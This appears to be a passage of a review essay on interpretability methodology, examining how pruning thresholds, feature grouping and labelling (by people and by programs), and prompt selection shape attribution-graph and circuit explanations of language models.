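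There is also little disagreement between the three graphs. Parekh measures their overlap as the number of edges in both graphs divided by the number in either, and gets an average of 0.13 for edges (0.34 for nodes). The edge overlap is low because the graphs differ so much in size. If each smaller graph were contained entirely in the larger ones, the overlaps would be 625/6,917, 625/25,478 and 6,917/25,478, which also average 0.13.

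Parekh's experiment with 25 settings is more informative. It combined five node thresholds from 0.6 to 0.95 with five edge thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and only 180 edges survived all 25 settings. The lowest pair of thresholds, 0.6 and 0.95, kept 625 edges from the same raw graph. At least one other setting must have removed each of the remaining 445, so the graphs can't all be nested.

The second pruning step is the likely reason. The nodes are always nested, because the program goes down the same list and stops at different points. But it ranks the edges again after removing nodes. When more nodes remain, stronger edges can join the ranking and push an edge that was just inside the top 95% out of it. Keeping more nodes can therefore remove an edge between two nodes that were kept under both settings. The 180 edges still retained 0.72 of the influence, so the strongest connections seem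 to remain across a fairly wide range of settings, at least on this prompt.

### What the stability score adds

For nested graphs, the stability score is a rough version of the influence ranking. An edge scores 1 if it is strong enough for the tightest setting, 2/3 if it first appears at the middle one, and 1/3 if only the loosest includes it. Parekh reports that edges kept under all three settings have about 70 times as much influence on average as edges kept under only one. This difference is unsurprising because the settings select edges by influence.

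Parekh also deleted individual edges from the graph, recalculated the total influence and compared the drop with the stability score. The rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly. Parekh attributes the modest value to the score having only three levels, which is plausible. But the test would be weak even with a higher correlation, because it changes only the graph and not the model, so it mostly compares one measure of influence with another.

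The better evidence comes from activation patching, in which the researcher damages a run of the model and then restores parts of it from a normal run. Parekh zeroed a random half of the model's internal states (one for each combination of layer and token position), restored those where the consensus graph has nodes, and measured how far the score of the correct token recovered. For comparison, Parekh also restored the same number of places in two control sets, one chosen at random and one that had a similar mix of layers and positions but excluded the consensus nodes.

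| Places restored | Average recovery | Prompts on which the consensus did better |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 19.4 | – |
| Random control | 6.8 | 18 of 20 |
| Matched control | 1.6 | 17 of 20 |

These are large differences. The abstract gives *p* = 0.0004 for the matched control, but the detailed results give 0.0004 for the random control and 0.0026 for the matched one. The detailed results must be right, since 17 wins out of 20 give 0.0026 on a two-sided sign test. With either value, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

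In a second version, Parekh replaced half of the states with states from another prompt instead of zeros. Average recovery was again higher for the consensus, at 7.3 against 3.5 and 0.4 for the controls, but it beat the random control on only 12 of 20 prompts and the matched control on 13. Neither result is significant on the same test. The size of the advantage therefore depends a lot on how the researcher damages the run, which is another analyst choice.

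Even the stronger version doesn't show that combining thresholds helps. To show that, Parekh would have needed a control that restored the places in a single ordinary graph, and with three nested settings the tightest such graph is identical to the consensus. The experiment does support the more basic claim that the places with high influence in the graph matter to the original model. But it restores whole internal states, so it can't test any particular feature or arrow.

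### Claims that depend on the threshold

Because the nodes are nested, a tight threshold is enough if the claim is only that a step exists. If a Texas feature survives pruning at 0.6, it also survives at 0.8 and 0.95. A tight threshold doesn't help with the nodes that Lindsey and colleagues tagged by hand in the Haiku graphs, since those survive whatever their rank.

Claims that something is absent are more fragile. On Parekh's example prompt, the 625 consensus edges account for 47% of the influence in the largest graph, and 6,214 edges kept by only one or two of the settings account for another 45%. Parekh suggests reporting this second group separately as possible alternative routes, which is probably the most useful idea in the paper. An analyst who concluded from the tightest graph alone that the model had a single route to "Paris" would have ignored more than half of the influence.

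Studies of an older kind of circuit, made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, suggest two ways to improve such experiments. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) chose the threshold on a control set of prompts and then kept it fixed for all the conditions it compared, so the threshold couldn't be adjusted to make the circuits look more alike. Moving to the next higher or lower threshold changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two or three, but changed a performance measure called transfer efficiency by at most 5.5 percentage points. The full procedure took about 736 GPU-hours, which limited how many thresholds could be tried. Pruning an attribution graph again takes almost no compute by comparison.

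*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies the size threshold along with seven other choices and compares the resulting circuits with random ones of the same size. On a scale where lower means more stable, the real circuits scored 0.27 and the random ones 0.42. Parekh's overlap figures lack this kind of control, which separates real disagreement from a difference in size. The smallest circuits also differed the most in what they did. This is a reason to be careful with very tight pruning, although the finding may not carry over to attribution graphs.

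None of these experiments varied the groups or the labels, though these choices could hide the effect of a threshold or make it worse. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the supernode for saying a word that starts with "D" has six features, so the diagram would look the same if pruning removed one of them. The supernode for saying "A" in second place has only one feature. If a slightly lower threshold removed it, the explanation would lose a step.

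## Comparisons of how people and programs group and label features

A small change in the threshold could delete a step from the acronym diagram only because one box held a single feature. The analyst decides which features share a box and how to label it, and in most published work a person has done this by hand. Several programs can now do this too, so researchers can compare their groups with human ones.

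### Why analysts merge features

Transcoders often split a concept into features narrower than the steps an analyst has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became less general as the transcoder grew. An analyst who wants a "say 'during'" box has to group narrower features to make one, and the features in the group will change from prompt to prompt.

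Ameisen and colleagues merge features that have similar contexts, outputs or connections, but these criteria can conflict. Similar contexts are a reason to merge the two occurrences of feature 15589 in the Dallas graph for Gemma, but the occurrences are at different positions and may well have different connections. Ameisen and colleagues also prefer groups whose members promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction.

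They tried, without success, to group features automatically, using methods that included clustering by decoder vectors (the directions in which the features write) and by the graph's edges. They judged these methods by whether they could produce all the groupings needed to illustrate their claims. This standard is slightly odd because it treats a grouping that doesn't fit the intended claim as a failure of the method rather than as evidence against the claim.

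### How the groups set the arrows

Once the groups exist, the software can calculate a single arrow between any two of them. Ameisen and colleagues give this formula for the arrow from a source group *S* to a target group *T*:

edge(*S*→*T*) = Σₜ [ *f*(*t*) × Σₛ *A*′(*t*, *s*) ] / Σₜ *f*(*t*)

The sums run over the nodes *t* in the target group and *s* in the source group. *A*′(*t*, *s*) is most naturally read as the share of *t*'s input that comes directly from *s*, and *f*(*t*) (frac_external in the original) as the share that comes from outside *t*'s group. On this reading, the arrow is a weighted average over the target nodes, and a node counts for less if it gets most of its input from other members of its group.

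Suppose the target group has two nodes. The first has an external share of 0.9 and gets 0.5 of its input from the source group, and the second has an external share of 0.3 and gets 0.1 of its input from the source group. The arrow's weight is (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.40. If the analyst removes the second node from the group, the weight rises to 0.50, although no edge between features has changed.

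Splitting the source group also changes the arrow weights, because the formula adds up the source nodes instead of averaging them. If the source in this example consists of four equally strong nodes, the analyst can draw one arrow of 0.40 or four arrows of 0.10. Hiding all arrows below 0.15 would then keep the connection in the first diagram but remove it from the second.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

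An analyst labels a feature from a sample of passages, so the label can easily cover more or less than the feature does. For example, Ameisen and colleagues first read an addition feature as "the sum ends in 5", which was too broad. The feature covers sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, 1,000 end in 5 and 200 are of this narrower kind, so the label covered five times as many sums as the feature.

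They also had trouble telling whether some features responded only to certain numbers or only seemed to because those numbers were common in the sample. In the second case, a label that named the numbers would be too narrow.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give another example of a narrow label in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They had a language model label the features in a graph of the Dallas prompt, and it labeled one "capital (economics)" because the sample passages were about things like loans and capital markets. The label fits those passages, but the feature was also active in a sentence about a state capital. This mistake is obvious because economics is out of place in a geography question. A wrong label that fit the expected explanation would be much harder to spot.

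Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels too, but generally found human ones more reliable. They still consider their own labels much too coarse. They suspect that a box called "harmful request", for instance, combines features with different functions at different depths of the model.

### Grouping features by their descriptions

Patel and colleagues automated both labeling and grouping with GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI. For each feature in a graph of Gemma-2 2B, GPT-5 mini writes a short description based on five passages that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups and goes through the rest in batches of 50. In a final pass it merges, renames or drops groups, and it can leave any feature ungrouped. Processing a graph with about 585 features this way costs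 around 60 cents, while a person may need one or two hours to do the same work.

The human baseline was a set of 15 annotated graphs from the circuit-tracer library. To score a group, Patel and colleagues had a language model describe it and then gave a judge model two tasks. In the first, the judge has to pick the only one of ten feature descriptions that belongs to the group. In the second, it has to pick the five of ten passages that activate features in the group.

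| Grouping | Right feature (chance 10%) | Right passages (chance 50%) | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Program, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Program, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| Program, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Program, all features, no final pass | 92.3% | 82.1% | 250.1 | 11.1 |
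| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |

The humans' groups and the program's groups are both far better than random ones. On the passage task, the program and the humans do about equally well. With two other judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the humans did very slightly better than the full program on this task.

The program's large lead on the feature task is less impressive than it looks because the task favours the program's sorting criterion. GPT-5 mini sorts features by their descriptions, and the task is to recognise a description. A human who groups two features because they feed the same later node gets no credit for doing so.

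The wrong options also come from ungrouped features in the same graph. The human annotators grouped only about 34 features, so the ungrouped ones probably include many relevant features that the judge could reasonably pick. When the program processes the whole graph, it groups most of those, so the remaining ones should be easier to rule out. This would explain why its score rises from 81.9% with the top 200 features to 93.4% with all of them, but not why it already leads with the top 50.

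The two tasks also do not test the names that the human annotators chose. A language model writes a new description for every group, including the human-made ones, so the scores reflect only which features people grouped together.

### Equal scores for different groups

Two groupings can get the same score and still give different explanations. Patel and colleagues show human and automatic diagrams side by side for eight of the 15 prompts. One prompt asks for the season after spring. The program made a "say summer" group, while the human annotator made a broader group for seasons and times of year. Only the program's version has a step that singles out the answer. For the prompt "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", the program separated countries, nationalities and languages, which the human had merged into broader groups. For a French prompt about Michael Jordan, the program added a "say football" group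 that competes with basketball.

The scores can also stay nearly the same when the grouping changes noticeably. The final pass reduced the average number of groups from 11.1 to 8.3, which would make a visibly simpler diagram, but it changed both scores by only about one percentage point.

Addition gave the clearest result. Patel and colleagues ran the program on graphs for about 200 sums and got 1,885 groups. A language model classified the group names, and only 12 described an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the others described surface features, such as "digit 1" or "plus signs", or the promotion of numbers in general. In a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87% on the feature task and 70% on the passage task. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about how the model works.

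The choice of sums may partly explain this failure. The mechanism they hoped to recover comes from work on Haiku, which produces "95" as a single token. In the examples they show, Gemma predicts only the first digit of the answer, such as the "5" in 519, so a lookup table for last digits would be of little use. But the groups also lack any step that estimates the rough size of the sum, which Gemma should need.

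### The missing state in 97 of 100 prompts

The program did much better on capitals. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half with an American state as the unstated middle step and half with a country. The program made a group for the right state or country on 97 of them. In two of the other three graphs, a person found relevant features that the program had not grouped, and the third graph had no relevant features.

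GPT-5 mini could in principle have named groups without relying on the feature descriptions, since its input includes the prompt and the most likely answers, and it can certainly identify the state Dallas is in. Its instructions are to take group names only from the descriptions. The program didn't create a group for the one graph that lacked the relevant features, but a single case is a weak test. The better evidence is that switching the groups off in Gemma lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling their activity raised it, which would be surprising if the groups had no basis in the features.

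The instructions also suit this task unusually well. They tell the program to use specific place names instead of broad categories and to protect intermediate reasoning steps, and they recommend keeping neighbouring states as possible competitors. The result is good evidence that the program can find the kind of step its designers had in mind. The program did badly in the addition experiment, which is the closest thing to a test on an unfamiliar mechanism.

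### Grouping features by their connections

GPT-5 mini's input doesn't include a feature's layer, position or edges, so it would have no basis for separating the two occurrences of feature 15589, which the human analyst put in different groups. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and groups features by what activates them and what they affect.

They point out that nobody had defined what makes a good group, because earlier groupings were manual, so they wrote their own definition. They require, among other things, that a group not mix features with opposite effects on the output, because they often saw such opposite effects among features with similar inputs. For each pair of features, they calculate how similar the inputs are and how similar the effects are, set negative values to zero, and take the harmonic mean. If the inputs have a similarity of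 0.9 and the effects 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. If the effects are opposed, the harmonic mean is zero.

An algorithm called spectral clustering then uses these similarities to divide the features into groups. It puts every feature in a group, whereas people and GPT-5 mini leave many out. Someone also usually has to choose the number of groups, which is one of the decisions automation was supposed to remove.

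### Grouping features by how they respond to probes

A third approach is to test each feature on new sentences. Birardi and Paulo (2026) do this in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, a later version of the 2025 paper on the same method. They have a language model write four or five short probes about the concepts in the original prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" for the Dallas prompt. They then measure each feature's activity on every word of every probe and use fixed rules to assign the feature a role.

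The probes can correct a misleading first impression. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in layer 20 is active only on the final "is", so it looks like a feature for that word. On the probes it is also active on "the" and "as", and its strongest response by far (about 63, against 3.6 on the original prompt) is on "the" in "the capital city". Birardi and Paulo therefore label it "Say (capital)", although it also responds, more weakly, just before "Austin" and "seat of government".

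The program applies the rules in order and stops at the first match:

| Role | Rule |
|---|---|
| Detects one word | Peaks on the same word in at least 80% of probes, and on no other |
| Promotes a word ("Say X") | Nearly always peaks on function words such as "is", at least twice as strongly as on content words, and is in layer 7 or later |
| Relationship | Average activity on a typical probe is more than 55% of the peak |
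| Detects a concept | Peaks on content words in at least half of the probes, or falls short of the "twice as strongly" mark above, or is in layer 3 or earlier |
| Excluded | Everything else |

Features with the same role and the same name then form a group. These rules are easier to check than GPT-5 mini's answers, but the cut-offs are still analyst choices. For example, if a feature is sharply active only on the word before "capital", the program adds it to "Say (capital)" in layer 7 but excludes it in layer 6. Birardi and Paulo chose this cut-off because they saw such features only in later layers of Gemma. They also chose the list of 87 function words, and the method failed on a French prompt until they added French function words.

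They admit that they refined the cut-offs on pilot graphs and list the lack of a formal sensitivity test as a limitation, but their appendix reports such a test. Moving each of the four main cut-offs by 10% changed the roles of between 0.05% and 1.5% of about 8,000 features, so the roles seem fairly stable, at least when only one cut-off moves. The test doesn't show whether the groups or the results below would have changed.

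### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo tested their groups by trying to change the model's answer. For example, to change "Sacramento" to "Austin", they weakened the features in the California groups and strengthened those in the Texas groups. They could use the groups for the city, state, capital or any combination, and counted a pair as a success if any combination worked at any strength they tried.

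They compared this with two controls. The first used random features from outside all the relevant groups, equal in number and spread across the same layers. They drew three random sets per pair and searched for a good strength in the same way. The second used the most influential features in the graph, regardless of label, up to the same total influence.

| Topic | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
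|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Birardi and Paulo developed the method on state capitals, so the other three topics are a fairer test. The labelled groups beat both controls on all three, though only narrowly for painters. The size of the advantage depends on choosing the best combination of groups for each pair afterwards. At the default strength, the best fixed combination for state capitals (state and capital, without the city) worked on 43.6% of pairs, and using all three groups worked on 31.5%. Both rates are still far above the random control's.

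Birardi and Paulo could compare their program's groups with human ones only for the Dallas graph, the only one in their data with a public human annotation. The program had put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, while the human annotator had put 21 features (22 according to the appendix) into five. Birardi and Paulo then tried to change the model's answer from the capital of each of the other 49 states to Austin. They always used the program's groups to choose which features to weaken, so the two conditions differed only in the Texas features.

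The program's groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38. The human groups used about 4 features per attempt on average, against 97 for the program's. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the names of the human groups, so that they strengthened the wrong features, no attempts succeeded.

Strengthening the 100 most influential features worked for only 6 states. But this control had one set of features per state, while the labelled groups had seven combinations. The success rates per combination tried were 30% for the program, 26% for the human groups and 12% for the control. Labels clearly help, but by less than the counts of 40 and 6 states suggest.

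The paper's breakdown by state can't show whether the human and automatic groups succeeded for the same states, because it must come from an earlier version of the experiment. It counts 22 states for which every method except the shuffled labels succeeded, which is impossible if the best influence control succeeded for only 6.

### What the instructions decide

All these programs make grouping easier to repeat, but they also move some of the analyst's choices to places where readers are less likely to look. Patel and colleagues publish their full instructions, so readers can see what they decided in advance.

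GPT-5 mini is instructed to produce a "cohesive attribution graph" in which each group should feel connected to at least one other. This discourages isolated groups, even though one might be a sign of a second mechanism. Any tidiness in the finished diagrams is therefore partly a result of the instructions.

One stage of the instructions also forbids groups for grammatical patterns "under any circumstances", although a more general passage allows for prompts that are about grammar. Four of the 15 prompts in the human comparison seem to be about grammar. For instance, "The keys on the cabinet" continues with "are" because "keys" is plural. A program that discards grammatical features could discard the mechanism behind that continuation. None of these four prompts is among the eight side-by-side examples.

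The code supports several versions of the instructions on how specific a group should be. Patel and colleagues used the default, labelled "a2", and don't report what the others produced. They also don't test a second model for the grouping. They repeated each scoring question with five random seeds, which averages out variation in the judge's answers but doesn't show whether GPT-5 mini would form the same groups twice. Birardi and Paulo's rules give the same groups each time if the probes stay the same, but a language model writes the probes, so they could change.

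Automation makes other choices easier to study. Patel and colleagues ran their program on two graphs for each of 100 prompts about capitals, one made of transcoder features and one made of the model's own neurons. It grouped 60% of the features but only 22% of the neurons. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder diagram had a Vermont group and the neuron diagram didn't. If a person had annotated the 200 graphs, such a difference could have come from a change in their standard, which would be hard to keep constant across so many graphs.

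Automation also helps researchers record unsuccessful searches. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had another language model rate them, and inspected the ten most promising. They present two as interesting, which is a modest yield, but readers know how many graphs the search covered. In one of the two, features for rivers are active before Gemma completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the sentence doesn't mention water.

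### Agreement between annotators

Ameisen and colleagues, Patel and colleagues, and Birardi and Paulo don't report how well two people agree when they group the same graph independently. The human baselines contain one annotation per graph, so they can't be used to measure this agreement either.

Agreement between two annotators' groupings is straightforward to measure with the adjusted Rand index, a standard score based on whether they agree about putting each pair of features together or apart, corrected for chance. A score of 1 means identical groups, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose one analyst divides five features into {a, b, c} and {d, e}, and another into {a, b} and {c, d, e}. They disagree only about where to put c and treat six of the ten pairs alike, but their score is only 0.17. Applying the index to real graphs would also require a rule for features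 that only one annotator left out.

Birardi and Paulo use this index to compare their rules with a clustering algorithm. They got about 0.51 for the division of features into four roles, and between 0.24 and 0.60 on the separate topics. Three standard methods for choosing the number of clusters gave 8, 10 and 13. This suggests that the data have no single obvious division, so two careful annotators could well disagree.

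Interpreting the automatic groups would also require a score for how well people agree with each other. If two people typically scored 0.9 with each other and 0.5 with the program, the program would be missing something that people see. If they also scored only 0.5 with each other, the human groups would be a poor standard for judging any program.

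## How the choice of prompts affects the explanation

Even if two annotators agree perfectly on how to group the nodes in an attribution graph, their agreement applies to only one prompt. Someone chose that prompt, usually from many, and papers rarely explain how.

The analyst picks a behaviour to study, such as addition, then a prompt wording that produces it, and finally which of the resulting graphs to publish.

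The choice of behaviour determines what the claim is about. It also affects how readers picture the whole model, because analysts tend to study what their tools can show. Attribution graphs in their original form don't explain why attention moved information, so a behaviour that depends mainly on attention makes a poor case study, even if it is common. A paper that presents many tidy mechanisms is therefore weak evidence that most of the model works that way.

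Sometimes one prompt reveals only part of a mechanism. When Lindsey and colleagues prompted Haiku with a question about which sport Michael Batkin plays, it generated an apology for having no record of him. They used the graph to trace the apology to "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat, but this doesn't explain how Haiku ever answers a question. To explain that, they needed a second prompt, about Michael Jordan, in which features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features.

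The prompt's wording determines which features are active, so it can add or remove a step in the diagram. If the claim is about addition in general, the step should also appear for other wordings of the same sum.

Choosing which graphs to publish doesn't change the graphs, but it affects how typical they seem to readers. Lindsey and colleagues included some less tidy cases. In one of their four medical examples, Haiku suggested asking a man with fatigue and swollen ankles about chest pain. Features for acute coronary syndrome supported this answer but received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was really weighing the possible diagnoses. Publishing only the other three examples would have given a neater impression.

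### Existence proofs and denominators

Lindsey and colleagues report that about a quarter of their prompts gave them satisfying insight, though they warn that this share is hard to quantify precisely. They call their case studies "undoubtedly a biased sample" and offer them as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a particular mechanism operates in a particular context.

One good case is enough to show that Haiku can plan a rhyme. In the couplet about a rabbit, for example, suppressing the "rabbit" features on the line break changed how the next line ended. To show that Haiku usually plans its rhymes, a paper would also need to report the number of poems examined, including those with no sign of planning.

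| Claim about Haiku | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It planned the rhyme in this couplet | One well-tested case |
| It usually plans its rhymes | The share of poems with planning in a described set |
| It improvises in the remaining poems | A way to distinguish improvising from a plan that the graph missed |
| It had no plan in this couplet | How often the method finds plans that are known to exist |

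The published evidence covers only part of this table. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, but they don't give the number of poems. They also don't know whether Haiku improvised in the other half or the transcoder had no features for the planned words.

They do give a denominator for a related experiment. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. This measures how often an injected plan controls the line, not how often Haiku makes a plan by itself. One of their listed successes ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit", so they may have counted successes more loosely than the text suggests.

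Their study of refusals has a better-documented set of prompts. They made graphs for 200 harmful requests from the public dataset Sorry Bench and ranked the features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused. This result supports a claim about refusals in general much better than their detailed graph of a single request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia does.

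Claims that a model lacks a mechanism are the hardest to support. Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find a dangerous mechanism with their methods would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe, since they could easily have missed it. A method that gives insight on a quarter of prompts will often fail to reveal a mechanism that is present.

### Five clear graphs from 5 prompts or from 40

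In a hypothetical example, one analyst tries five couplets and gets five clear graphs of planning. Another tries 40 couplets and also gets five. If both publish only their five graphs, readers can't tell the two studies apart.

Both sets support the claim that planning sometimes happens. If each analyst drew their couplets at random from the same large pool, the 95% confidence interval for the share that gives clear graphs of planning is 48–100% for the first analyst and 4–27% for the second. So a method could succeed on all five prompts and still work only about half of the time.

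The reasons for the failures matter too. A graph may be unreadable, or it may clearly show the model improvising.

| Invented result | Planning | Improvising | Unreadable | Possible share of these couplets with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 couplets, no failures | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 40 couplets, all failures unreadable | 5 | 0 | 35 | 12.5–100% |
| 40 couplets, mixed failures | 5 | 15 | 20 | 12.5–62.5% |

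Haiku could have planned every rhyme even if 35 graphs were unreadable. But if 15 graphs clearly showed it improvising, "Haiku plans its rhymes" would be wrong as a general statement about these couplets.

The number of prompts tried can also matter for existence claims if the individual graphs are ambiguous. Suppose that one graph in ten looks like planning by accident. The chance of getting five such graphs from five prompts would be one in 100,000, but the chance of getting five or more from 40 prompts would be about 37%. Olah and Jermyn's defence of qualitative work relies on patterns too detailed to arise by accident, so it assumes that the real rate is far below one in ten. This is plausible for a graph with a dozen clearly related features, but less so for a step with only one feature whose label is debatable.

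### Rewording a prompt

Ameisen and colleagues document their choice to put "calc:" in front of "36+59=" and give their reason for it, so a reader can see how the prefix might limit the explanation. The small model's graph explains how the model adds with the prefix's help, and the model may use a different method without it. In Haiku, the prefix might have triggered a special calculator-like mode.

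Lindsey and colleagues have some evidence that their explanation of how Haiku adds 36 and 59 doesn't depend on the wording of the original prompt, "calc: 36+59=". They asked Haiku for the same sum in an ordinary chat, with an instruction to answer in one word, and traced the answer "95". The graph had the same set of input, addition, lookup-table and sum features as the original. This is limited evidence, since they tested only one rewording of one sum.

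Translation is a more drastic rewording. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and drew much the same diagram for each. Of the 27 features in the boxes they call multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 shared features fell below the pruning threshold in at least one language. An analyst working only in French would have had a partly different set of features to label, though the diagram might well have come out the same.

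Three prompts can't establish how much Haiku shares between languages in general, so the researchers also compared features on a larger set of translated paragraphs. For each pair of languages, they measured how much the active features overlapped between the two versions of each paragraph, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Translations shared many more features in the middle layers than at the beginning and end of the model. The comparison is properly controlled, but it doesn't measure how the features connect.

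### The same task with rarer words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran a stricter experiment on the older kind of circuit, which is made of attention heads and MLP layers. It held the task fixed, changed one property of the prompts many times, and tested whether any differences in the circuits mattered.

The model's task was to copy a word. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model had to continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the model's training data and drew each prompt's words from a single band. They matched the bands for word length and used only lowercase words. A fifth set of prompts served as a control and mixed the bands in proportion to the words' natural frequency.

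They then used an automated method called ACDC, which goes through a model's connections and replaces what each one carries with its value from a corrupted prompt. If the output hardly changes, ACDC removes the connection. They ran it on five sizes of Pythia (a family of open language models) with five sets of words, using three fresh samples of prompts for each combination, and got 75 circuits.

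The table compares these circuits by their connections and by their accuracy when they run without the rest of the model. Overlap is the share of two circuits' combined connections that appear in both, the same measure Parekh used.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
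| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, two circuits found with prompts from different word-frequency bands typically share little more than a third of their combined connections. Circuits from the same band differ almost as much, so most of the variation comes from drawing a new sample of prompts. The circuits also work nearly as well on other bands as on their own. The differences between bands are therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

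Swapping the model's internal state at the last position between prompts from different bands gave more direct evidence of a common mechanism. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time. In these models, the connections found for at least three of the five sets did almost as well as the complete circuits.

The researchers' main result, that connections specific to one band keep 81–97% of their benefit on other bands, may be less striking than it sounds. They define these connections as those found for only one band and add them to the core common to all five sets. In every model, this closes the whole gap between the core and the complete circuit, which is 76 percentage points in the largest model. Yet they also report that connections found for only one band contribute almost nothing. The test therefore probably added all of a circuit's connections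 outside the core, including many shared with other bands, which would help on those bands too.

In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones, a difference that the averages in the table don't show. The researchers attribute it to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words keep more connections. Even so, an analyst who used only common words would have got a circuit that fails on more than a quarter of prompts with rare words.

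To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate experiments confirmed that the two rules used different components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, the circuits again differed but worked on each other's prompts, though the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

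For attribution graphs, this is mainly a reason not to read too much into a difference between two prompts. If the graph for one wording includes a feature that the graph for another lacks, the model may still be doing the same thing. But the Darmstadt researchers didn't test whether the features inside a component specialise, and attribution graphs describe the model at the level of those features.

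### Resampling the data and changing the settings

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They studied circuits found by attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of each connection, averages the results over a set of prompts and keeps the strongest connections. Attribution patching is a different method from attribution graphs, despite the similar name.

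The experiments used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B on three standard tasks: the greater-than task with years, subject–verb agreement, and completing a sentence with the right person's name. They changed the data in three ways and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped. They also measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

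| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Méloux and colleagues resampled the original dataset 100 times with replacement, so each new dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out roughly a third of the originals. They suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording, while the particular connections vary with the sample of prompts.

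This ranking is a bit odd, because a new set of prompts is also a new sample. It may be partly because the resampled datasets contain fewer distinct prompts. The prompts for subject–verb agreement also were not paraphrased, so the averages in the table probably don't cover the same tasks. The figures show that the data can change a circuit considerably, but they aren't good evidence that rewording matters less than resampling.

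Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the greater-than task, one version of the method gave a circuit with 10 connections and another gave one with 28. Their overlap was 0.086, or three shared connections. The difference in size explains some of this low overlap, because circuits of these sizes can have an overlap of at most 0.36. But both circuits gave a different output from the full model on about 20% of inputs, so neither was clearly better. For the task with names, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared connection between circuits of six and nine. That result is less worrying, because every circuit for that task gave a different output from the full model on at least 69% of inputs, and there is little reason to expect circuits that don't work to share connections.

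Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the data at least 100 times and tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. None of the Pythia models reached 0.8 even within a single band, although their circuits worked equally well on each other's samples. The comparison is loose because the Darmstadt researchers drew new prompts instead of resampling old ones. Still, the result suggests that a rule based only on overlap would reject some circuits that do the same job.

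These numbers don't transfer directly to attribution graphs, because each graph describes one prompt and involves no average over prompts. Computing a graph again with the same settings should give the same graph, so variation between prompts appears as differences between graphs. The most relevant result is probably from GPT-2 Small, where Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection on individual prompts and found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean. A connection with an average effect of 1 would therefore often have an effect of about 0.5 or 1.5 on a particular prompt. The strength of an arrow in an attribution graph could plausibly vary as much, but this result doesn't establish that, because it was measured on connections between whole components.

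### What to record about the prompts

A minimal prompt record has five items. Researchers have published each item for at least one experiment, but not all five for the Haiku case studies.

| Item | What it should include | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | The prompts that the analyst could have chosen | The public dataset of harmful requests that Lindsey and colleagues used |
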